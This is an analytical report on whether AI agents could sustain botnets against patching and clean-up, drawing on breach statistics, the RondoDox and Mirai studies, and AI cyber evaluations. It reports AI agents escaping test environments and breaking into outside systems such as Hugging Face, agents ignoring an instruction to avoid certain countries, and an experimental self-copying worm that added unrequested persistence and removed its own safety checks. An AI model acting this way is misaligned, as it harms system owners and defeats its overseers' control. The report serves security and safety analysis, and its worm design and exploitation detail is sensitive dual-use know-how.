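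Such an agent would also need a model and the computing power to run it, whereas a hijacked camera costs its operator almost nothing to keep. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this dependence is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can monitor its users and cut them off. Attackers can switch to open-weight models, as Anthropic has seen some do after running into its safeguards, but they then have to find the computing power themselves. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, far more than a home router can hold. To run on its own botnet, an AI would need to capture powerful servers, which are scarcer than routers and usually better guarded.

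### The record of AI-run operations

The best-known early case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributed it to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used AI agents against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This supports the labour explanation, because a few people could direct work that would once have needed a large team. But Hughes and colleagues note that the agents mainly coordinated widely available tools rather than inventing new ones, and cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign because the group used Anthropic's own model.

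In July and August 2026, three AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered outside systems without permission during tests. TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots* gives the sequence:

- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It had combined stolen login details with a zero-day.
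- On 30 July, Anthropic reported several cases. In one, a model got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. In another, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before its removal.
- On 5 August, Meta admitted that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's service.

Red Sky Alliance's *llm cyber capability (2)* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute described a fourth case, in which agents invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into a live open-source project.

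The Hugging Face case is the most relevant to persistence. According to the company, as quoted by Scientific American, the agent carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments and moved its command and control between public services by itself. An agent that replaces lost machines and channels without waiting for a person would be harder to stop with a takedown.

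These incidents are much weaker evidence on whether an AI could sustain a botnet. The agents broke into systems, but they did not have to keep control of many captured machines while owners cleaned and patched them. They also did not have to earn money or find computers to run on, since their developers supplied the models and the computing power. The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the company's models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

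Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within six to 12 months. Several security specialists told Sabin that this was unrealistic, partly because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. When Anthropic repeated the warning in October, Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quoted an expert who detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

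The AI-run botnets that have appeared are modest. In July 2026, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a man who persuaded Google's command-line agent that he was an authorised security tester. ToxNetV2, which followed in August, includes a human approval step.

The nearest thing to a self-sustaining botnet is an AI agent that the security company Symantec found in October. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that its makers designed it to carry out a complete attack without human help. It searches the internet for unprotected AI systems, then uses them to steal login details, mine cryptocurrency and recruit more AI systems. *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the agent's instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without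 supervision, and that each successful break-in is meant to pay for the next.

This design gets around the constraint Lee describes. The victims supply both the model and the computing power, so the operator has no account for an AI company to close and no bill to pay. The design also supports Hughes and colleagues' warning, in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, that the immediate danger comes from poorly secured AI systems rather than from criminals' own use of AI.

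It is unclear whether the design works. Symantec's decoy systems received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these figures measure contact with decoys, not the number of machines captured. As of early December 2026, no report had shown this or any other agent capturing systems faster than their owners secured them, or rebuilding a botnet by itself after a takedown.

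## Patching against automated discovery and exploitation

An operator can recapture a cleaned machine only if there is still a way into it. Patches close these ways in one at a time. The operator's success therefore depends largely on whether AI can produce new ways in faster than owners install patches, and on how many machines are never patched.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw usually begins as a programmer's mistake and can go unnoticed for years. If an attacker finds it first, owners have no patch to install. A researcher who finds it first normally tells the software's maker privately and waits for a patch. The maker then releases the patch with a short advisory, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, the public list of known flaws. Owners then have to hear about the patch, test it and install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker fixed.

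Attackers never use most flaws. Condon, Baines and Black (2026), in *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, counted just over 40,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers. By the end of that year, about 10,500 of them had exploit code, attackers had used 422, and botnets had used 23. The botnet count was less than half the previous year's, though reports of botnet activity often arrive late.

Ransomware gangs often attack before a patch exists. More than half of the 2025 flaws that Condon and colleagues link to ransomware were discovered because criminals were already using them. Botnet operators mostly attack later. Their scans reach decoy machines run by researchers, so an operator who used a zero-day across the internet would soon reveal it. Old flaws also still give operators access to many routers.

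### RondoDox, a botnet with 174 exploits

The RondoDox botnet, which appeared in May 2025, shows how an operator can use a very long list of exploits. Godinho, in *RondoDox Botnet*, identified 174 of them in attacks on decoy machines up to February 2026. The operators tried many exploits on each address, regardless of the device there, and used 49 different ones on their busiest day in October. They dropped nearly half of the 174 after one day, presumably because those captured too few devices. In January 2026 they cut the list from about 40 exploits to two, one of which targeted React2Shell, a flaw made public a month earlier in software behind many websites.

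Godinho gives dates for 11 flaws from 2025. RondoDox used three of them within five days of publication, including one that it used two days before publication because exploit code was already public. For most of the others it took at least 100 days. Two of the flaws became public before RondoDox existed, which explains some of the delay. But Condon and colleagues, who run their own decoys, also concluded that the botnet was generally not an early adopter.

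Verma, Patel and Dulude disagree in *The Industrialization of Botnets*. They write that botnets now use new flaws within hours, and that RondoDox was exploiting a flaw in Belkin routers before the flaw appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. Condon and colleagues first saw that attack about four months after disclosure. For React2Shell, the two accounts are much closer, at under 12 hours and three days. Decoys can miss the earliest attacks, so the true delays may be shorter than Godinho's dates suggest. Even so, the fast cases were probably exceptions, limited to flaws that were getting a lot of attention.

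The operators also made basic mistakes. Their first wave of attacks lasted 12 minutes because the exploit was invalid, and at least one later exploit apparently could not work as built. An AI agent that tested each exploit on a copy of the target would probably catch such errors. It could also cut the delay from several months to days.

How much a botnet operator would gain from speed depends on the devices. RondoDox draws heavily on home and small office routers, which owners rarely update. If a router will still have a flaw in five years, an operator loses little by exploiting it four months late, except to rival botnets. Speed matters far more against machines whose owners install patches.

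### How fast owners patch and attackers strike

In 2024, Verizon's annual data breach report found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical exploited flaws, while attackers took about five days to start using a new one. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch in the 2026 edition was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from the 38% that CyberScoop reports for the previous year.

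The reason seems to be more work, not slower staff. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) analysed more than a billion repair records that his company, Qualys, contributed to Verizon's report. Each record covers one case, meaning one flaw on one machine. Cases involving flaws from the government catalogue rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Owners who closed a case still took a median of nine days after detecting it, and they closed more cases than ever. But 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier.

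About 9% of cases had no prospect of being closed soon. If owners had kept closing cases at the rate of the first 28 days, as the simple model assumes, only about one case in a million would still have been open after a year.

Other measurements show slower patching. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median patching time of 87 days. These figures depend on what the researchers count, because a company may fix a flaw on most of its computers within days and still need months to reach the last one.

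The time attackers take to exploit a vulnerability varies even more. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated the average time to exploit at minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the average first attack came a week before the patch. This is a mean, so a few zero-days that spies used in secret for months could lower it considerably. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7, which reported it for the third quarter of 2026.

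VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws gives a less dramatic picture, perhaps because it includes flaws of every age. The table combines 2025 data from Condon and colleagues with the update in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Time from publication to first known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
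| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

In both periods, attackers started using just under two fifths of the flaws within a month. But the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Attackers seem to be reaching flaws of intermediate age sooner, while the share they exploit by the day of publication has shrunk.

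The US government has responded with a much shorter deadline. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws first and put off the rest. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most serious. Priority depends on whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether it is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them. The order does not bind companies or households, which own most of the machines useful to a botnet. The catalogue is also incomplete. It gained 82 flaws in the first half of 2026, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 that attackers were using and Garrity lists 495.

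### How well AI finds flaws and builds exploits

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent attracted attention by finding a single exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In May 2026, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview and other models. Garrity is unimpressed because he could trace only 126 of the findings to published flaws, and attackers had used just one of those.

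Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 published flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI. That is about the same as the rate for flaws in general, so flaws found by AI do not appear to be unusually dangerous. But these are flaws that researchers found and reported. A criminal who found a zero-day with AI would not publish it, so Garrity could count it only after somebody noticed the attacks. Few Glasswing findings have been published, perhaps because many are minor or wrong, or because software makers have not dealt with them yet.

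Botnets have mostly needed to exploit public flaws, which is a separate skill from finding new ones. The best evidence on this comes from a campaign that began on 31 August 2026. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, summarises an investigation of the campaign by the security company GreyNoise. One operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program, using two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote the exploits and obtained a list of targets. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting with an empty workspace.

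When the full campaign started the next morning, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. This would be a tiny botnet, since Mirai captured more than 60,000 devices within a day. The speed of preparation is more notable, because it took hours, while RondoDox's operators often needed months.

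Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that in November 2026 Google found a tool that uses AI to turn patches into exploits. Agents can sometimes find a flaw without a patch to work from. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer whose agents found one from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. If this is common, private warnings to software makers become risky, because a few leaked words may be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. Attacks on PHP in October began before the patch was out, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

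Success rates are harder to estimate and depend heavily on the task. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview took over a whole network in three of ten attempts, but that is a poor guide to how often it can write a single working exploit. Cheaper models can evidently exploit some public flaws, but we can't infer from the 395 victims how many other flaws the same agents would have failed to exploit.

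Condon and colleagues found that many AI-written exploits published in 2025 did nothing. The first one for React2Shell was presented as working but did not exploit the flaw, and defenders at many organisations wasted time on it. Criminals who copy such code will waste time too, unless their agents test it.

Unsurprisingly, then, the effect on actual attacks was small at first. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has shortened attacks from months to hours, but Verizon's researchers mainly blamed organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Garrity's data up to June also suggest a small effect, with about 200 flaws coming under attack within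 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in the two previous years.

More recent evidence leans the other way. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Together with the August campaign, this suggests that the delay between an advisory and a working exploit no longer provides much protection, at least for flaws that agents can exploit.

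### Ways in that need no new flaw

Some security specialists see all this as a distraction, because attackers rarely need zero-days when known flaws, weak passwords and careless settings are enough. Breach statistics partly support them. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with an exploit of any kind. Passwork adds that stolen or guessed logins started 13% and played some part in 39%. Mandiant's figures, as reported by SecurityWeek, are 32% for exploits, 11% for phishing and 9% for stolen logins.

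These are break-ins at organisations, though, where an attacker can deceive the staff, which isn't possible with a device like a security camera. The evidence on connected devices is more relevant to botnets, and it supports the sceptics more strongly. A study covered by Geller (2026), in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*, found that flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to such devices. Fortinet's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026) describes a new botnet that spreads through a router flaw from 2021 and by guessing weak passwords. Antipov (2026), in *Тысячи заражённых D-Link, сбои связи как маскировка реальной компрометации*, reports on another that has infected thousands of D-Link devices, with flaws from 2013 still being exploited.

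So an operator can build and keep a botnet without zero-days. But defenders already contain botnets of this kind. Known flaws and weak passwords give access to only a limited set of machines, and many operators compete for them. An operator who wants to retake machines after their owners have patched them needs a new way in, and the sceptics' argument doesn't apply to that case.

Patching replaces faulty code, so it doesn't fix weak passwords such as "admin" or settings that unintentionally open a camera to the whole internet. In those cases, the software is working as its maker intended. A maker could send out an update that forces every owner to choose a new password, but this would lock some people out of their own devices. In the simple model, a machine with a weak password or bad setting never joins the patched group and stays vulnerable until somebody changes the password or setting.

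AI adds little to password guessing, which Mirai had already automated. It may help more with finding unusual misconfigurations. A fixed script checks only for mistakes its author thought of, but an agent can examine an unfamiliar system and find, for instance, that one of its services requires no login.

### Machines that never get a patch

Many routers are worse off because there is no patch or no practical way to deliver one. Manufacturers stop supporting a model after some years, but owners keep using it for as long as their internet works. Even when a patch exists, the owner may have to find it on the manufacturer's website and install it by hand. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers during the Mirai outbreak because it managed them remotely, but nobody has that kind of access to a router bought in a shop. Cheap TV boxes raise the same problem, since many come from little-known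 brands that offer no updates.

It is often unclear who is responsible. *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) traced routers from one manufacturer, ZBT, to brands in countries including the United States, Germany and Russia. Baines's team bought a router on Amazon from a small company in New York and found a hidden program in its built-in software that tried to contact a forgotten domain. When the team took over the domain, hundreds of other routers contacted it. Owners of these routers cannot rely on a patch, because it would probably have to come through the same suppliers that delivered the hidden program.

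Publishing a flaw in a device that no longer receives updates can do more harm than good. Owners learn at most that they should buy a replacement, while botnet operators learn a way in that will work until the device is replaced. If AI finds many more flaws in old routers and researchers publish them, botnets may benefit more than owners do.

### Whether flaws run out

AI might eventually run out of flaws to find in existing software. Each program contains a finite number of mistakes, and once its maker has fixed one, nobody can exploit it on an updated machine. Attackers and defenders who use similar models would also tend to find the same flaws. That favours whoever searches first, and software makers can search before they release a program. Garrity expects that giving defenders the best models will, for now, help them more than it helps attackers.

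Programmers keep writing new code, which brings new flaws. Suppose it adds *a* exploitable flaws per year, and defenders find and fix a share *d* of all existing flaws per year. The number of unfixed flaws then settles at *a*/*d*. With 1,000 new flaws a year and a tenth of existing flaws fixed each year, it settles at 10,000. If AI doubles the amount of new code, with as many mistakes per line as before, but lets defenders fix four times the share each year, the number falls to 5,000. If AI increases *a* and *d* by the same factor, the number stays the same. AI therefore reduces the number of unfixed flaws only if it speeds up finding and fixing them by more than it increases the supply of new ones, which it could limit by writing cleaner code.

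Nobody has measured *a* or *d* well enough to know whether the stock is growing or shrinking. Garrity reports that the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months. This could mean that researchers are draining the old stock quickly, that there is more new code, or both. Some new products are adding flaws. Garrity found 28 flaws in AI software, including tools for building agents, that attackers had begun exploiting.

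The number of exploited flaws rose by only 10% in the same period. It may still catch up, because many attacks come long after a flaw is published. But the small rise also suggests that attackers already had enough flaws to use. They exploited about one in 100 of those published in 2025. Defenders could fix a large share of flaws without hindering attackers much, unless they fixed the few that give access to very large numbers of machines.

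The speed of human review also limits patching. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports of flaws, many written by AI, arriving faster than reviewers can check them. The backlog led the software project cURL and a bug bounty programme at HackerOne to stop accepting reports. While a report waits for review, an attacker who finds the same flaw independently can still exploit it. Even after a patch is released, the flaw remains on every machine that has not installed it.

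### What an operator would have to keep up

In the simple model's worked example, the botnet survives if new exploits reopen machines a quarter as fast as owners patch them. If owners patch half of their machines within 43 days, the operator needs a new exploit about every 248 days. If patching half takes 87 days, as Moody's found, one every 502 days is enough. If owners everywhere took the new American deadline as their guide, and half of all machines had the patch within three days, the operator would need one every 17 days.

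These intervals, which look easy for an operator with AI to meet, assume that each exploit reopens every patched machine. If each exploit reopens only a random fifth of them, the operator needs new exploits five times as often, or about every 50 days at the 43-day pace. Most real exploits reach far fewer machines than that. RondoDox used 174 exploits in less than nine months, or about one every day and a half, and abandoned nearly half of them after a day. Of the 23 flaws from 2025 that botnets used, only three were used by more than one known botnet. Flaws like React2Shell, which open a large group of machines that the operator could not reach before, are scarce.

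AI would help attackers most if it regularly found such flaws, or if it exploited each public one before most owners had patched. The second seems closer to happening. At the pace in Abbasi's data, about 86% of machines are still unpatched after four days, and between 9% and 35% after 100 days. An operator who attacked on the fourth day would have roughly two to ten times as many targets as one who waited 100 days, but would have to infect them before they were patched and then keep control of them. Patching a machine blocks new infections through that flaw but does not necessarily remove malware already on it.

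An operator who only wants neglected devices needs much less. In the worked example, a botnet survives without any new exploits if more than a fifth of the machines never get a patch. Abbasi's 9% would be too few, but his data come from organisations that track their flaws, and the share among home routers is probably much higher. This helps explain how botnets have lasted for years with old exploits. Old exploits would not be enough for an AI that needed captured servers to run itself, since server owners are more likely to install patches.

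## Cleaning infected machines and the risk of re-infection

Malware often stays on a patched machine until somebody removes it. For ordinary botnets, measured removal times range from a day to many years. Evidence on AI attackers comes mainly from test networks, where researchers have measured how well agents capture machines but not whether they can recapture them after a clean-up.

### Conficker after its operators left

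Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, built one of the largest botnets ever. Defenders redirected its bots to a sinkhole, and the operators abandoned it. The number of machines that stayed infected after that is a good measure of clean-up, because nobody was working to keep them infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to track the infected machines for six years.

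Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end. In the median country, the number of bots fell by 37% per year. At that pace, a botnet takes 18 months to halve and almost ten years to lose 99% of its machines. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of this decline may have come from people upgrading Windows or buying new computers rather than from clean-up.

Several countries, including Australia with iCode and Germany with BotFrei, had set up national centres to help owners clean their machines. The Register (2015) reports that the researchers found no evidence that the centres had any effect. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries.

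The abandoned machines were still a risk. About 284,000 of them were also infected with GameOver Zeus, malware from a newer botnet, according to The Register. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* says they made up as much as 10% of all GameOver Zeus infections. A computer that nobody has cleaned for years is probably open to other botnet operators too.

Defenders may be able to clean up more machines than they did with Conficker if they try harder. The sinkhole had made the botnet harmless, and Asghari and colleagues think some internet providers saw too little danger to bother their customers about it.

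### Quarantine for customers with Mirai

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider with several million customers to test Mirai clean-up directly. They found that more than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai worldwide belonged to home broadband networks. A provider is often the only organisation that can identify and contact the owner of an infected device on such a network.

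This provider quarantined infected customers by limiting them to 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and sites with clean-up tools. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could usually end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. They monitored the customers for another 21 days and counted anyone whose infection reappeared as never cleaned.

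| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The groups were small, but the difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant. The email had no measurable effect. In later interviews, only half of the customers who were sent the email remembered receiving it.

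The control group did surprisingly well. Mirai disappears when a device loses power, and 37% of the group's infections vanished within an hour. On the provider's network for businesses, which probably switch their devices off less often, only 58% of infected customers were clean after two weeks.

For five months, the researchers followed 97 customers from an earlier round of quarantine, and Mirai reinfected only five of them. Reinfection was far more common in the laboratory, where the team infected seven vulnerable devices, rebooted them and reconnected them to the internet. Mirai reinfected six, after average times of between two and 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

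The owners' actions explain part of this gap. Of the 60 customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something. Many misunderstood the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera, yet 90% of the customers who mentioned doing this had clean devices within two weeks. The control group received no instructions, but most of its devices also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

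Laboratory results on re-infection, including those for AI, may overstate the risk to devices in homes. A test device is exposed to the whole internet. At home, the owner may have reset the router in a way that hides the device from outside, or may have unplugged the device or thrown it away, in which case even a more capable attacker could not reinfect it.

The trial can also be used to estimate γ in the simple model. If owners clean devices at a constant rate, the control group's 74% implies a γ of about 0.1 per day, the same value as in the worked example. Quarantine raises it to about 0.18. When owners patch slowly, this increase would be enough to stop the botnet of a moderately adaptive operator from spreading. If the operator's monthly exploits each reopen a fifth of the patched machines, R falls from 1.7 to just under 1. It would not be enough against a very adaptive operator whose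 exploits each reopen all the patched machines, because R falls only from 3.6 to 2.0.

Conficker lasted longer than Mirai on infected machines largely because it saves itself to disk and survives a restart. Çetin and colleagues expected the high clean-up rates to fall once attackers learned to make malware survive restarts on connected devices, and saw early signs of this. AI might help attackers learn this faster, because they have to work out a different method for each device.

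### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on how an AI attacker spreads. They built an adaptive worm that runs on an open-weight model from 2025, which they did not train further. The model fits on a single GPU, the type of processor used for most AI models. The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each run lasted seven days, with no human help.

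The worm examines a machine, suggests possible weaknesses, tries an attack and uses the result to choose its next step. Conventional software around the model stores its findings, checks new plans against earlier failures and forces a change of approach when an attack stalls. Once the worm controls a machine, it installs a copy of itself, which looks for further targets. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying because the model made too many mistakes when it had to write them itself.

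| Stage | Average per run | Share of 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator-level access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Installed a working copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The paper's figure of 73.8% of the network is higher because it is calculated from the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified rather than from all 33 machines. Copies of the worm made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven at most.

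Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It could do this because the researchers had given it a searchable library of published vulnerabilities. For two of the flaws, a single document with public exploit instructions was enough. So the worm can start using a new exploit without anyone rewriting its code, but the experiment did not test whether it could discover a flaw or write an exploit without such help.

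Of the 33 machines with planted weaknesses, only ten had a catalogued software flaw, the kind a maker's update would fix, as the intended first way in. The other ways in included reused passwords, services that required no login, and programming mistakes in the fictional company's own applications. Cleaning all 33 machines and installing every available update would have left most of these open.

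The worm needed about five days to reach half of the network, whereas Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the hundreds of language model requests that each target requires. They expect the time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

If such a worm spread no faster than it does now, prompt cleaning would keep it small. Reaching half of 33 machines in five days means capturing about 3.3 per day. If the worm kept up that rate while defenders removed each copy after a day and a half on average, roughly the pace of the quarantine trial, it would hold only about five machines at any time. This rough calculation suggests that a company able to notice the worm within a day or so would not need to respond at machine speed.

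### How unreliable attempts add up

Guan and colleagues report that 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. Adding up their figures for each machine gives 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, probably because the higher figure leaves out attempts that never found the right weakness. In two thirds of the failures, the worm had found the weakness and chosen a suitable method but got the details wrong, for example by misplacing a quotation mark.

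The worm still captured most of the network because its copies kept trying. They reserve targets so that two copies don't attack the same machine at once, and they share any passwords they find. When one copy gives up on a machine, another can start again with a different line of reasoning. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

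1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.44, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 69% after two attempts and 90% after four. The runs show the same effect. Only nine of 44 attempts on one Linux server succeeded, but copies skip machines the worm already holds, so the worm presumably captured the server in nine of the 15 runs.

Repeated attempts helped much less where the model lacked the necessary skill. On two of the web servers, 101 of 103 attempts failed. The worm's success rate on the harder one was one in 54, and at that rate it would need more than 120 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting in. Every copy runs the same model, so the copies probably tend to fail in the same places. A better model would help with these machines far more than additional copies would.

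Retrying also helps an attacker after a clean-up. A cleaned machine that still has its old weakness will face the same attack again, and the attacker already knows what worked.

### Limits of the worm experiment

Every machine had at least one weakness that the researchers knew could be exploited, so the simple model starts with s = 1. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, the worm would spend most of its time on machines it couldn't infect, and its infection rate would fall by a factor of about ten. Every machine could also reach every other machine, which Guan and colleagues call the worst case for a defender, since many companies divide their networks into separate parts.

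The test network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody responded to the roughly 66 exploitation attempts in each run. The researchers also left out features that would have hidden the worm, so a criminal's version might be harder to notice.

The worm is designed to install its model on captured machines with GPUs and run on stolen computing power, but in the main experiments all 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers provided. Each copy sent its requests back through the chain of copies that had created it to the machine where the run started, which forwarded them to the pool. Removing that first machine would presumably have cut off all the others, so these runs did not test the claim that the worm can survive without a central server.

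Guan and colleagues tested the theft of computing power separately. The worm started with the administrator's login details, so it didn't have to break in, and it installed its model and a working copy of itself on GPU machines in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Nobody has shown the whole cycle running for days without outside help, with a worm breaking into a GPU machine, installing its model there and using it to capture the next one.

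The shared pool could have made the worm look faster or slower than it would really be. Guan and colleagues note that an attacker starting with a single GPU might get stuck waiting for answers. But the pool did not grow as the worm spread, which may help explain why the number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first. A worm that kept finding GPUs might speed up.

### Re-infection after cleaning

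Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies can recapture machines that defenders have cleaned. This is their most important claim for containment, but they did not test it. None of the 15 runs involved cleaning a machine, closing its weakness and waiting to see whether the worm could return, and the appendices describe no such test.

The researchers describe an accident that comes close. In one run, they mistakenly packaged a file containing the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. The researchers excluded this run from their results.

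The accident shows that one surviving copy can undo a clean-up if the old way in still works. Mirai had already shown this when it reinfected devices that owners had rebooted without changing the password. To get back into a machine after defenders had closed the original weakness, the worm would have to find a new one, and the accident does not show that it could. Most of the test machines had only one planted weakness, so closing it might have kept the worm out for good, but real computers may well have others.

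In two other incidents, the agent took steps that could make the worm harder to remove. In one run, it set up a captured machine to restart the worm automatically if anyone stopped it. In another, it scheduled a task that relaunched the worm at intervals, and the copy came back after the original process had ended. The researchers had neither asked for this nor rewarded it. Measures like these let malware survive a reboot, and the agent apparently came up with them because it was trying to keep its copies running.

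The agent also edited its own code, and several times it removed a safety check that had stopped a copy from starting. The researchers therefore checked each captured machine from outside instead of relying on the worm's own records. Defenders would have to do the same, because a scan run on a computer that malware fully controls may wrongly report that it is clean. Erasing the machine and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy is safer but takes longer, and few people could do it with a home router.

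### Stronger models in the UK's simulated networks

The worm's model was small and, by late 2026, more than a year behind the best models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far agents running on much stronger models can get through simulated company networks without help. The agents in these tests do not copy themselves.

AISI's first large network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

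Within weeks, a later version of the same model did better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had solved before, in three of ten.

In both networks, the agent starts with some access and has to take over the rest. An attacker who still has access after an incomplete clean-up is in a similar position. A model that can get from one machine to full control of a network could probably regain much of the lost access, provided the other weaknesses had not been fixed.

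In December, AISI published results for a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no way in planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50.

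| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

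GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to completing The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. Its failure therefore shows that better security stopped a model that could take over most of a weak network. That protection lasted only until the next generation of models arrived within months.

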